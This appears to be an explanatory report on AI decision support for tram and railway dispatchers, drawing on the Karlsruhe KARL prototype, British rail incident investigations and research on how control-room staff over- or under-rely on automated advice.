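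Developers can trade false alarms against misses, but someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss. The frequent-alarm model is worthwhile only if a missed short turn is at least 50 times as bad as a false alarm. That is conceivable if the dispatcher dismisses each false alarm at a glance. But if the dispatcher follows a false alarm, Kopp and colleagues think it can affect passengers about as badly as a missed short turn. They asked dispatchers what balance would be acceptable and got no general answer, because it depended on the situation.

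### Gaps that better data could close

The largest gap was that the model received none of what drivers, wardens and the emergency services had told the control centre by radio or telephone. The control centres did not record their radio traffic, and the developers had no access to live operations.

Dispatchers write a log, but it is patchy and has little structure. It sometimes contains personal details of people involved in an accident, which somebody may have to remove by hand before anyone can analyse the text. The entries also come late, because calling an ambulance has priority over typing. The dispatcher wrote up the 17:10 accident at 18:40, but a suggestion would have been needed by 17:22. A model trained and tested on the finished log would have information that a live system could not yet have had, so its test results would be too good. The data therefore have to show when each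 piece of information arrived.

Kopp and colleagues propose recording the radio traffic, transcribing it and extracting the facts automatically. A language model could do the extraction, but it would still need recordings, and it would not establish whether a report is true. When a driver says that the track will be clear in ten minutes, the dispatcher can ask again and judge from the reply how reliable the estimate is. Kopp and colleagues consider this judgement necessary even if the software has a full transcript. A data set could at least record the driver's first estimate, the warden's later one and the actual duration, so that a model could learn how far off early estimates tend to be.

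The data were also split between systems, with vehicle positions in the control system and the log in another, and the arrangement differed between operators. A common database would solve the technical problem, but the project could not access systems sold by other suppliers. An operator could avoid this by including a right to its own data in the purchase contract.

The shortage of examples is harder to fix. Developers often drop some of the common cases or repeat the rare ones during training. The KARL team tried both and found that LightGBM performed just as well without them. Neither method adds new examples of rare decisions such as short turns. A simulator can supply more disruptions, as it does for Deutsche Bahn's KI Dispo, but these come with no dispatcher decisions to imitate, so a model trained on them needs another measure of success.

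Meanwhile, much of the data had gone out of date. Years of construction had changed the stops, lines and timetables, and lines had been repeatedly rerouted around building sites. Instructions for handling disruptions had also changed on some sections, so an order that was correct in the old data could be wrong under the new rules. Because the model worked with particular stops and lines, the team could not retrain it until the rebuilt network had produced enough new data. At a little over three short turns a day, it takes about ten months to collect a thousand. Describing a stop by its properties, such as the distance to the next place where a tram can turn, might keep some of the older examples usable after a rebuild.

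### What only the operator can settle

Even a complete record would consist of decisions made in a hurry, and Kopp and colleagues assume that many of them were less than ideal. A model trained on these decisions will repeat them, and presenting them as recommendations may turn a habit into something like a standard. Control centres review larger incidents afterwards, but the conclusions do not go into the data.

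Cases in which nobody ordered anything are even less reliable. A dispatcher may have looked at a late tram and decided to leave it alone, or may have been on the phone about an accident elsewhere and never noticed it. The data look the same either way, and the model learns that no short turn was needed. Some of the 50 false alarms may therefore have been good advice. The precision of 2 per cent measures agreement with past dispatchers, and how often the advice was right cannot be calculated from these data.

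Learning from past dispatch decisions requires judging them by their results, which operators often lack the means to do. According to Hösch in *Konzept für reisenden-zentriertes Störungsmanagement in multimodalen ÖPNV Netzen*, they can see only some of the effects of a disruption and cannot assess a measure before taking it. Data on passenger counts, missed connections and waiting times would help, as would a reviewer who remembers the circumstances of the decision, such as a power cut in the next street.

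A tool can also avoid imitating past decisions by predicting something that can be checked. In the Chicago bus trial, software forecast delays and supervisors decided whether to order a short turn. They looked for eastbound buses so late that the delay threatened the return trip, and turned some of them a few stops before the terminus. Rodriguez and colleagues plotted each shortened trip with the buses before and after it, and most were evenly spaced. This was a small proof of concept with no comparison group, but a delay forecast can still be checked against the actual delay, whatever the supervisor did about it.

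Dispatchers also disagree with one another. Their companies often give them no uniform instructions, so they rely on local knowledge and on impressions from conversations with drivers. Suppose 100 rows have identical inputs and dispatchers ordered a short turn in 40 of them. If a model always suggests a short turn for these rows, its precision on them is 40 per cent, and if it never does, it misses all 40. Passenger loads or the weather may explain some of the difference once the data include them. The rest reflects who was on duty. Adding the dispatcher's name would improve the prediction, but the tool would then recommend different measures to the early and late shifts in the same situation.

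Much of this stems from the operators not having settled what a good outcome is. They put passenger satisfaction first and particularly want to avoid leaving people stranded at a tram stop. But they have no written rule for weighing a longer journey by diversion against a few cancelled trips. A short turn involves a similar conflict between the interests of passengers at the end of the line and those of everyone else.

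Other methods have the same problem, because reinforcement learning would need the ranking of goals as a reward and an optimiser like ADA-PMB's needs it as weights. Kopp and colleagues suggest if-then rules as a promising alternative, because these would not depend on distorted historical data. They add that someone would first have to interview dispatchers to establish the rules, which would be a lot of work as long as dispatchers decide so differently from one another.

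The model could help an operator see which criteria its dispatchers seem to apply. The team used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input pushed a prediction up or down. In one suggested short turn, the delay and the distance to the end of the line counted in favour, and the distance from the start counted against. Dispatchers saw little use for such explanations in the middle of a disruption, but an operator could study them in a quiet hour. The model is weak, so the results would only be a starting point for discussion.

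### What a usable data set would need

| Requirement | Gap in Karlsruhe | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and telephone reports as text, with the time each one arrived | Calls unrecorded, log late and patchy | Developers, once the operator allows recording |
| One data set that joins the control system and the log | Separate systems, some of them closed to the project | Operator and suppliers |
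| Start and end dates for each version of the network and its instructions | Old lines and old rules mixed with current ones | Operator's planners |
| Passenger loads | Missing from the prototype | Operator, from counters or estimates |
| A mark where a dispatcher deliberately left a tram alone | Choice and lack of time look the same | Dispatchers |
| A later judgement of whether the measure was right | Review results not stored | Experienced dispatchers |
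| A written ranking of goals | None agreed | Operator's management |

Marking a decision as deliberate has to take almost no time, or dispatchers will skip it when it matters most. One tap on a list of late trams might be enough. Judging 3,000 short turns afterwards, at ten minutes each, would take only 500 hours, or about three months for one person, and a sample would be enough to start with. The sample should include very late trams that nobody turned, because reviewing only the short turns that were made cannot reveal the ones that dispatchers should have ordered. Once a tool is in use, the data also need to include which measures it proposed. Otherwise, the next model would be trained on the tool's advice as if it were the dispatchers' own decisions.

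Choosing among seven algorithms was a comparatively small part of the task. Richta, writing about railway projects at DB InfraGO, confirms a rule of thumb that IT work and organisational change take 95 per cent of the resources, and models and algorithms only 5 per cent. She also wants the people who enter data to learn what it is used for.

### The project after 2023

In 2023 the developers planned to add passenger loads and to improve the model before any practical use. The whole KARL project ran from April 2021 to March 2026, according to *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis* (Schmitting, 2024), the closing report of a motoring club that left the project early. The club had worked on a travel-advice assistant, so its report does not cover what happened to the tram prototype.

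INIT still presents the prototype as a success. INIT's *Jahresbericht 2026* (2026) describes an assistant that relieves staff and stabilises operations by recommending suitable measures during disruptions, based on comparable past situations. INIT's *Using AI to Support Staff and Improve Operational Efficiency in Public Transport* also describes "tangible relief" in the control centre. Neither document gives precision, recall or measured time savings. The assistant may have improved a great deal since 2023, but the matrices remain the only firm evidence of its performance, and its recommendations still depend on how well dispatchers handled past disruptions.

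INIT also sells RESPONSEassist, a disruption tool that guides dispatchers through steps the operator has written in advance and fills in prepared templates for passenger information. A newer function in INIT's control system lets the dispatcher circle the blocked area on a map, then finds the affected lines and proposes diversions. INIT (2025) announced in September that DB Regio Bus Baden-Württemberg would use RESPONSEassist in all five of its regional companies. Such a tool can guide dispatchers only after the operator has agreed on what they should do, and in KARL that agreement was missing.

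## What wrong advice does to passengers

The false alarms in the Karlsruhe tests delayed nobody, because no dispatcher saw them. In service, a dispatcher who followed one would make passengers get off a tram that could have taken them home. They could lose a few minutes or an hour, depending largely on what is coming behind that tram.

### Kinds of error

Advice can fail in other ways than recommending the wrong measure. The examples in the table are based on the invented accident at 17:10, in which a wreck blocks a tram line until 18:05.

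| Error | Example | Effect on passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measure | The tool sends every tram along a parallel street that is already full | Trams queue between stops and people miss connections |
| Right measure, too late | The tool proposes a short turn after the tram has passed the last points before the wreck | People sit in a tram that can neither go on nor turn back |
| Advice based on stale facts | The track is clear, but nobody has told the tool, which keeps turning trams back | People change to a crowded bus for no reason, and the displays still announce a closure |
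| No advice | The solver finds no usable plan in time | The dispatcher loses the minutes spent waiting for one, while more trams run up to the blockage |
| Conflict with a neighbouring area | One area turns its trams at a stop where the next area is already turning its own | Trams wait outside the stop, and the two areas tell passengers different things |

Evaluators can easily overlook that advice came too late. The short turn in the second row is a good plan at 17:13 but useless at 17:16, so anyone who judges it without checking when the advice was given will mark it as correct.

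It is often fine for the system to give no advice. Briem found that Karlsruhe dispatchers took measures far less often than disruptions occurred, and did so mainly to reduce delays to a level that the operator could afford and passengers could tolerate. Dispatchers therefore need to know whether an empty screen means that nothing is worth doing or that the calculation has failed.

One error usually causes several kinds of harm. A tram stuck in a queue arrives late and full, and some of its passengers miss their connecting bus. Briem notes that those passengers can often only wait for the next bus or hope that the control centre helps them.

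False information makes a disruption worse for passengers because they act on it. Someone who expects a 45-minute blockage may walk or take a taxi, while someone who expects a five-minute one waits. If a tool sends its plans directly to the passenger displays, the operator has to make sure that a withdrawn plan is removed from the displays too.

### A short turn in passenger-minutes

Suppose a late tram is carrying 30 people towards the end of its line. The tool recommends turning it back early so that its return trip is less late. The 30 passengers have to get off and wait ten minutes for the next tram, while 90 people travelling the other way avoid a six-minute delay. All these figures are assumed. Counting one minute of one person's time as a passenger-minute,

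lost: 30 × 10 = 300

gained: 90 × 6 = 540

net gain: 540 − 300 = 240

On these figures the dispatcher should accept. But now the driver of the next tram reports by radio that it is full. The 30 passengers have to wait for the tram after that, 20 minutes in all, and the calculation becomes

540 − (30 × 20) = −60

The short turn now does more harm than good, even though vehicle positions and delays are the same. A tool that uses only those data would still show a gain of 240. A dispatcher who took the driver's call should reject the recommendation, but a colleague at the next desk who didn't hear the call would probably accept it.

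The result turns negative once the average wait exceeds 18 minutes (540 / 30). It also depends on how full the next tram is. If 12 of the 30 passengers can board, the loss is 12 × 10 + 18 × 20 = 480 passenger-minutes, and the short turn still saves 60. If only six can board, gain and loss are equal. Live passenger counts could supply much of this information, but they would not include a door fault that the next tram's driver has just reported and that may take the tram out of service.

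Connections can matter as much as crowding. Suppose the next tram has room for everybody, but five of the 30 passengers miss an hourly bus. They get home 60 minutes late instead of ten, which adds 5 × 50 = 250 passenger-minutes and turns the gain of 240 into a loss of 10. The calculation also leaves out people at the stops that the tram no longer reaches. If 24 of them each wait ten minutes longer, their extra waiting alone cancels the gain of 240.

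A dispatcher who sees only the figure 240 can't see any of this. The tool could instead display the most important assumption, such as "next tram has room for 30", which the dispatcher can check against radio reports in a second or two.

### What the interlocking does not prevent

The interlocking blocks conflicting routes whatever an advisory tool recommends, so wrong advice should not cause trains to collide in normal operation. This does little to protect passengers stuck inside a train, or people at risk when staff work around the equipment. In all the cases that follow, people made the decisions without AI advice, but a tool could recommend some of the same decisions.

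On 2 March 2018, ice on the conductor rail stopped a commuter train from drawing enough power to leave Lewisham station in south-east London. *Self-detrainment of passengers onto lines that were still open to traffic* (2019), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes what followed. At 17:32 the driver told the signaller by radio that the train was having trouble with its power supply. Two minutes later the signaller set the route for the next train. That train stopped at a red signal ten metres short of the platform, blocking a junction, and a third train then blocked another junction behind it. Within 18 minutes, ten trains had stopped. The consultants Southwood Rail Consulting and Arthur D. Little, who also reported on the incident, estimated that several thousand passengers were on the nine trains stuck away from platforms.

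The interlocking worked throughout, keeping the signal red because the first train had not cleared the track ahead. But after 63 minutes in a crowded train without a toilet, a passenger opened a door and climbed down onto a line with a live conductor rail. Another train had passed that door two minutes earlier. More than 30 people left the second train, and three from the train behind it crossed tracks that were probably still live. Nobody was seriously injured, but most of the trains stood for about four and a half hours, partly because staff could not restore the power with people on the track.

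The signaller had followed a habit that normally saves time, bringing the next train up close so that it can enter the platform as soon as the first one leaves. Holding it one signal further back would have let the signaller send it to another platform instead. Network Rail, the infrastructure manager, gave its signallers no guidance on routing trains during disruption.

A dispatching tool could easily make the same choice. The track equipment showed a train starting to leave the platform, and only the driver's call revealed that it might not get far. An optimiser that minimises delay would also favour moving the next train up behind it, unless its objective penalises stopping in a bad place.

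The harm from stranding passengers can justify holding a train back even when a failure is unlikely. Suppose closing up saves one minute for 1,000 people, while a failure strands 3,000 people for 270 minutes. The possible saving is 1,000 passenger-minutes and the possible loss is 810,000. If holding the train back prevents the whole stranding, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeds about 1 in 810. After the 17:32 call, the chance was surely much higher. RAIB observes that London Underground normally holds trains in platforms when one stops unexpectedly. According to RAIB's follow-up record, Network Rail has reported that its own work on avoiding blocked junctions is complete.

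The control centre was also slow to notice. The signal box supervisor mentioned the trouble in three calls to the centre, but each time spoke to the train company's staff. Network Rail's incident controller, at a nearby desk, learned of it only after the second train had been standing for 38 minutes. The first train's colour on the train-running display could not change as things got worse, because the display used the same colour for every train more than 20 minutes late and this one had started its trip 67 minutes late.

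Signalling staff could have authorised the second train to pass the red signal and enter the platform once there was room. They took more than an hour to decide to do this because they kept expecting the first train to clear the line. RAIB's *Summary of Learning 4* (2020) describes a wider problem of control rooms putting off intervening because they expect a train to move at any moment. A tool that forecasts a departure in two minutes, and makes the same forecast two minutes later, would encourage controllers to wait.

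**Kentish Town, 2011.** Wrong technical advice affected this case, but it came from people. On 26 May 2011 a train from Brighton to Bedford lost power as it approached St Pancras in London. A branch had caught in its pantograph, the arm that collects current from the overhead line, but nobody had found it. According to RAIB's *Safety incident between Dock Junction and Kentish Town* (2012), the train stood at St Pancras for 20 minutes in the evening peak and filled with 700 to 750 people, though it had only 482 seats. The train company's controllers preferred not to empty it there, partly because their managers had criticised them for crowding the station in an earlier incident. They sent it on towards Kentish Town before a technician arrived, and three minutes later it failed between stations.

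Another train of the same type had passed soon afterwards and could have come back to help. But depot staff and the manufacturer told the controllers that the software would not work properly with two eight-coach trains coupled together. In fact, the two trains could have run coupled, with normal control of power and brakes. The controllers did not feel competent to challenge the advice, so they gave up the plan. They chose a train that staff first had to split at a depot, and it reached the stranded train almost two hours after the failure. The other rescue might not have been quicker, but the wrong advice led the controllers to reject it before they could compare the two.

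Meanwhile, the passengers were getting hotter. Research that RAIB cites predicts that a crowded train of this type without air conditioning becomes uncomfortable after 40 to 50 minutes and intolerable after 70 to 90. About half an hour after the failure, the driver told groups of passengers that help was five minutes away, which was wrong by more than an hour. The loudspeakers then stopped working. Passengers opened doors for air, which triggered a safety device that stops the train from drawing power.

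Staff closed the doors, but passengers reopened them. Eventually the driver, with the signaller's authority, switched off the safety device to end the delay. He moved the train slightly to test the coupling while people were climbing down at the rear. The train then ran into Kentish Town at up to 27 km/h with at least two doors open. Nobody needed hospital treatment, but the delay had become dangerous.

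RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* lists the resulting recommendation on stranded trains as implemented, but similar incidents continued, including the one at Lewisham. RAIB's *Passengers self-detraining at North Pole Junction* describes another in west London in July 2019, when about 30 of the 500 to 600 people aboard a train got out onto the live railway. Poor information can have the same result without a long delay. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) found that anxious passengers on the London Underground evacuated themselves when they received no suitable information and did not see staff taking the action they expected.

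A wrong fact can also put people directly on the track. RAIB's *Detrainment onto live track near Peckham Rye* (2018) concerns a London Overground train that stopped just short of a station, with about 450 people on the train. Control room staff misunderstood where it was, according to Rail Technology Magazine, and after they gave instructions, the driver began evacuating passengers with the power still on. About 80 people climbed down close to the live rail before a manager stopped the evacuation. An interlocking checks routes for trains, so it could not have rejected those instructions.

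Two regional trains collided head-on on 9 February 2016 on a single-track line at Bad Aibling, Bavaria. Eleven people died, and one of the badly injured died two months later. According to *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), the report by Germany's federal rail accident investigators (BEU), the signaller had already cleared one train to leave Kolbermoor and had probably forgotten about it. When he tried to clear the signal for the other train at Bad Aibling, the equipment correctly prevented it.

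The signaller took this for a fault. He twice switched on the substitute signal, a light that lets a train pass a red signal regardless of what the interlocking allows. BEU found that only Germany and Austria let signallers use such a signal freely without also requiring trains to run on sight or slow down considerably. BEU suggests that the equipment could block the substitute signal while an oncoming train has permission to leave.

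The signaller at Bad Aibling had been playing a game on his phone. Pachl (2019), in *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling*, accepts that the game distracted him but does not think it explains the accident by itself. The control panel did not clearly show the direction for which the line was already reserved. The rulebook explained what to do about a fault, but not how to find out whether there was one. When the signaller noticed his mistake, he pressed the wrong one of two similarly named emergency call buttons, and his call reached track workers instead of the drivers. BEU concluded that the right call could have prevented the collision.

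Dispatching advice could have made such a mistake more or less likely. A recommendation to send the second train, based on data that omitted the first, would have supported the belief that the line was free. A tool that reads the routes already set, as ADA-PMB does, might have drawn attention to the oncoming train. Both are conjecture, but they show why an assessor should ask what the screen displays when the interlocking refuses a recommended move. Pachl favours a Swiss rule that staff must first assume the refusal has an operational reason, and may treat it as a fault only after ruling that out. DB Netz, the predecessor of DB InfraGO, adopted the same wording in 2018.

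Pachl also warns that pressure to improve punctuality leads people to criticise fallback procedures as too cautious. A tool could add to that pressure by displaying the minutes of delay each precaution causes but not the accidents it prevents.

The defence therefore applies only to collisions, and only while staff do not bypass the interlocking. Bad advice can still help to strand people or encourage staff to bypass a protection. Several other things have to go wrong before anyone gets hurt, and how often bad advice would lead to injury cannot be judged from these investigations. That estimate belongs in the safety case. The defence hardly applies to buses or to trams running on sight.

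### Who bears the harm

Adding up passenger-minutes can favour a plan that makes the same people wait every time. A short turn on an outer branch, with only eight people aboard and the next tram 30 minutes away, would save 90 people six minutes, just as the earlier short turn does.

| | Busy line | Outer branch |
|---|---|---|
| People who have to get off | 30 | 8 |
| Wait for each of them | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
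| Passenger-minutes lost | 300 | 240 |
| Net gain | 240 | 300 |

The tool would favour turning the tram around on the outer branch, even though each passenger there waits three times as long. It would select the same branch again the next day because few people use it, and poor service may well reduce their number further. Karlsruhe dispatchers sometimes send a late tram to the end of a neglected branch anyway, which this calculation would count as a mistake.

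An operator can correct for this by giving long waits more weight. If the tool squares each person's minutes before adding them up, the benefit to the 90 people becomes 90 × 6² = 3,240. The loss on the busy line is 30 × 10² = 3,000, so the short turn there is still just worthwhile. The loss on the outer branch is 8 × 30² = 7,200, so the short turn there is clearly wrong. Another option is to limit how long any stop may go without service, which would be easier to explain to the public.

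Disabled passengers can fare worse than the average in any of these cases. Suppose one of the original 30 uses a wheelchair and waits 60 minutes instead of ten because the wheelchair space on the next tram is taken. The net gain falls from 240 to 190, and the recommendation stays the same. Even giving this passenger's delay a large extra weight might not change it. It would be safer to require every plan to include a usable onward journey for disabled passengers, so that the tool cannot trade it for time saved by others. The control system may not know that a wheelchair user is on board, but the driver may, so the controller may again have to learn this by radio.

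The same applies to replacement transport. *Enhancing Railway Disruption Management*, from Europe's Rail, describes a module that forecasts how many buses or taxis a disruption will require and compares plans on efficiency, cost and passenger service. The module is being tested with real operators' data. A plan could do well on all three measures and still send the only bus with a ramp to the wrong end of the closure. Stranding is also harder on people who cannot climb down from a train. At Lewisham, passengers got out in the dark onto snow-covered ground, many without help, and anyone who couldn't had to stay on a train that was losing its lighting.

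The priority weights in the objective function can put some train companies at a disadvantage. Suppose one company runs fast trains with a weight of 1.5 and another runs stopping trains with a weight of 1. Whenever two of their trains meet, one has to wait four minutes. Delaying the fast train adds 6 weighted minutes and delaying the stopping train adds 4, so the stopping train always waits. With ten such meetings a day, the company running stopping trains bears all 40 minutes of delay.

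The stopping train's passengers also lose time, and the weights may not reflect how many of them there are. If that train carries 300 people and the fast one 100, each wait adds 1,200 passenger-minutes of delay to save 400. The company running the stopping train may also start its next trips late, because they use the same vehicles and crews.

A company that runs mostly on crowded lines will lose more time under any rule, so a difference in total delay does not prove unfair treatment. A regulator could get a clearer answer from cases where two companies' trains met and either order would have caused about the same unweighted delay. If one company's trains had to wait in 80 out of 100 of those cases, the infrastructure manager would have to explain its weights.

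## When dispatchers trust the advice

Advice can help or harm passengers only if a dispatcher follows it. An operator can therefore measure trust by what dispatchers accept and reject. Each recommendation is either right or wrong, and either accepted or rejected, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher accepts | Good advice used | Over-reliance |
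| Dispatcher rejects | Under-reliance | Error caught |

Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and two dispatchers each accept 80 of them.

| | Dispatcher A | Dispatcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Right advice accepted | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 20% |
| Over-reliance | 20% | 80% |
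| Right advice accepted plus wrong advice rejected | 92 | 68 |

Dispatcher B accepts four in five recommendations whether they are right or wrong, and so does no better than chance at telling them apart. Accepting every recommendation would score 80, which is higher than B's score. B's acceptance rate alone does not reveal either problem.

Researchers use both kinds of measure. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes a reliance rate based on all of a user's decisions, and a stricter measure based on agreement with wrong outputs. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) defines over-reliance as the share of cases in which people follow an incorrect recommendation. The operator should divide a dispatcher's mistakes by the number of wrong recommendations, as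 in the table, because dividing by all recommendations would make almost any dispatcher look careful if the tool is rarely wrong. A's four mistakes are 20 per cent of the wrong advice but only 4 per cent of all advice.

To judge whether dispatchers were right to follow or reject advice, somebody has to know whether the advice was correct. An instructor can plant errors in a simulator, but in service an experienced colleague has to judge the case afterwards. Asking dispatchers how much they trust the tool is easier, but their answers don't show whether they catch its mistakes.

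### What wrong advice does to a decision

Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used an air traffic control task in which participants had to detect conflicts between aircraft. Compared with working without an aid, they were more accurate when the advice was right and made more errors when it was wrong. When they gave the correct answer despite wrong advice, they took longer than in comparable decisions without an aid. An aid that was right only 75 per cent of the time influenced their choices less, so they adjusted to its quality.

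Rejecting wrong advice therefore takes time, which a dispatcher may not have when a tram is approaching the last points before a blockage. A tool can also make decisions worse overall even if it is right more often than not. Suppose a dispatcher decides correctly in 80 per cent of cases alone, 95 per cent with right advice and 60 per cent with wrong advice. (These percentages are invented.) If *r* is the share of advice that is right, the tool helps when

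95r + 60(1 − r) > 80

which means that *r* has to exceed 57 per cent. If the dispatcher relies on the tool so heavily that wrong advice cuts the figure to 30 per cent, *r* has to exceed 77 per cent. Teaching dispatchers to catch wrong advice can thus be worth as much as a considerably better algorithm. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, cite a meta-analysis that found automation to be worse than useless below 70 per cent reliability. The threshold for a dispatching tool will depend on the task, and on how much more harm a wrong measure does than a missed improvement.

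### British signallers and automatic route setting

Some of the most relevant railway evidence concerns Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which has run on parts of the British network for decades. ARS sets routes from the timetable and decides the order of late trains itself, rather than only advising the signaller, so signallers show distrust by intervening. It doesn't indicate which route it will set next.

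Balfe and colleagues observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All had used ARS for at least five years. In each observation, a researcher noted the signaller's activity every five seconds from 16:30 to 18:00. The signallers also rated 19 statements about ARS. They spent between 1 and 19 per cent of their time intervening. The amount varied widely even between signallers at the same workstation with nearly identical traffic, and one signaller chose not to use ARS at all.

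The signallers who intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted ARS and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Their ratings of its competence were similar to those of the signallers who intervened most. Laboratory studies had consistently found that reliability and competence mattered most, but the researchers had thought other factors might emerge here because signalling automation has to be highly reliable in any case.

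The result is only suggestive, because it compares just eight signallers who intervened little with five who intervened a lot. The researchers compared high and low groups on 19 statements for three kinds of activity, which makes 57 tests. Nine of these looked significant, and about three would by chance. The researchers also watched one signaller twice at the same workstation, on two days without problems, and he intervened far more on one day than on the other.

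The study also did not judge whether the interventions were right. Signallers who rarely intervened were more likely to feel certain that ARS would deal with a situation even when they had no reason to expect it. That could be well-founded confidence in a familiar system or over-reliance.

In *Impact of Automation*, the same researchers, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, used a simulator to study automation during a disruption. Six experienced signallers from a London signal box worked through the same half-hour of traffic three times, once with ARS, once with fixed automatic routes and once by hand. After 15 minutes, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale.

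| | Workload before the closure | Workload after it | Score against the timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARS | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |
| Fixed automatic routes | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| By hand | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |

Workload stayed lowest with ARS throughout, but workload ratings doubled when the platform closed. Signallers who had mostly been watching now had to mark the platform as blocked, so that ARS would not send trains there, and route trains around it by hand. With ARS, they spent about six minutes of every 15 sitting back and watching, compared with about 20 seconds when they set every route themselves. Signallers in the field study often intervened straight after sitting back, so they may still have been paying attention.

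The experiment was small, and the researchers kept telephone calls to a minimum. In a real disruption, calls take up much of the dispatcher's time, so the jump in workload could well be larger.

### Workload, early errors and false alarms

A heavy workload can make people rely on automation more or less. In laboratory work that Balfe and colleagues review, people running a simulated pasteurisation plant turned to unreliable automation once they could no longer cope by hand. But overloaded operators are also more likely to abandon automation when its mistakes create extra work. If dispatchers accept more advice during a serious disruption, the advice may be useful, or they may have stopped checking it.

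Small errors can greatly reduce trust, even when they do no harm. Balfe and colleagues also cite evidence that trust falls furthest among people who expected the most from the automation. A supplier that promises too much may therefore lose dispatchers' trust in the first weeks. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) summarises experiments with a simulated decision aid in which people relied on the aid more once they knew why it made mistakes. This is an improvement only if the aid is good, because a convincing explanation can also restore reliance on a poor one.

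The best account of false alarms comes from air traffic control. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms and held discussions of about an hour each with 12 of them. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool flagged were never conflicts, and that the skill was in weeding those out. Another considered a tool right about 90 per cent of the time but remembered the situations in which it had been misleading. Controllers shared this knowledge with one another, and different shifts used the same tools differently. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool does not have to be perfectly dependable, as long as its users know where it is unreliable.

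However, controllers see those alerts every day, whereas a dispatcher may see advice on a blocked junction a few times a year. Experience also helps only up to a certain number of false alarms. One Karlsruhe model produced 50 for each correct suggestion. A dispatcher who dismissed everything it suggested would be under-relying on it completely, but this would still be a sensible way to work, because it would agree with past practice 98 per cent of the time.

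Newcomers are a particular concern because, although they have the most to gain from correct advice, they probably know too little to recognise mistakes as well as experienced staff do. The signallers in both railway studies had at least five years' experience, whereas the Karlsruhe tool was meant to help new and substitute dispatchers.

### Ways of presenting advice

The examples below mostly use the earlier case of a fast train stuck behind a slow one.

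| Display | Example | Problem it should correct |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | "Let the fast train overtake" | Slow decisions and overlooked conflicts |
| Ranked options | "Overtake: 7 minutes. Keep order: 8 minutes" | Treating a close decision as a clear one |
| Reasons for and against each option | "Overtaking saves the fast train 5 minutes and costs the slow one 4" | Accepting or rejecting without weighing the alternative |
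| Confidence value | "90 per cent likely to reduce delay" | Treating all advice as equally reliable |
| Feature attribution, such as SHAP | "Main factors: delay, distance to end of line" | Rejecting advice because its basis is hidden |

The third approach is evaluative AI, which the power-grid tool GridOptions uses. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect it to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because operators have to apply their own expertise instead of just saying yes or no. GridOptions searches for plans that differ from one another, since three near-identical plans would offer no real choice. It compares them on grid security and on how complicated they are to carry out. A dispatching tool could do something similar by showing how many drivers and signallers the dispatcher would have to call for each plan.

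The paper reports no test of whether operators catch more errors this way. It acknowledges that the first version does not directly address trust or learning and that the tool still needs measures of uncertainty. It also suggests letting operators enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's. This might be the most useful addition for dispatchers, because they could check their first idea instead of abandoning it. But the same model produces the totals for all the plans, so one track closure missing from the model could make every total wrong.

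Confidence values have a similar weakness. Suppose a tool gives 900 recommendations on ordinary days, of which 95 per cent are right, and 100 during serious disruptions, of which half are right. Overall, 905 of the 1,000 recommendations are right, so a displayed confidence of 90 per cent looks accurate, but it is far too high during serious disruptions. The operator has to check the figure separately for the situations in which dispatchers need the tool most.

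Feature attributions can't show what is missing from the data. If the data doesn't cover crowding, the factors that SHAP lists for a short turn could all be correct and sound convincing even though the next tram is full. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, a well-known pitfall. In its own experiment, example-based explanations reduced over-reliance, and people working with the AI did better than either did alone.

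*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also found a benefit. Its explanations highlighted or described the path that a simulated AI had taken through a maze. They may have helped because people can check a path by following it. A list of factors gives them much less to check. Neither experiment tested control-room staff, but together they suggest that an explanation is useful when it helps somebody find a mistake, and risky when it only makes the advice sound reasonable.

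Research in control rooms has not settled when operators trust AI advice. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, analysed 25 recent studies in depth. Twelve dealt with trust, seven with explanations and only two with railways. The reviewers found that researchers seldom measured trust rigorously. Utrecht University's *Understanding decision-making and human-AI collaboration by railway planners* describes a project with the Dutch train company NS and the infrastructure manager ProRail on how working with AI affects railway experts' decisions, but reports no results yet.

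SHAP may suit people who have more time. A manager planning the next few hours can study the reasons for a forecast more easily than a dispatcher with drivers waiting on the radio. *Explainable real-time predictive analytics on employee workload in digital railway control rooms* (Sobrie, Verschelde and Roets, 2024) applies SHAP to workload forecasts for the Belgian infrastructure company Infrabel. The forecasts are meant to help managers prevent both overload and long idle periods.

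### What the Karlsruhe dispatchers objected to

The Karlsruhe developers wanted every suggestion to show the factors behind it, and thought a short list of the most influential ones would be most practical. Kopp and colleagues found little enthusiasm for explanations among the dispatchers they spoke to, based on interviews, workshops and conversations at several transport companies. The prototype never went into service, so the dispatchers were judging a planned tool, but they knew the work it was supposed to support.

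Their most practical objection was that they have no time to read detailed explanations during a disruption. This fits Briem's finding that dispatchers cannot look anything up in the first phase. It rules out a SHAP chart as the main display, but a single line of text could still work, as could a full explanation after the line has reopened.

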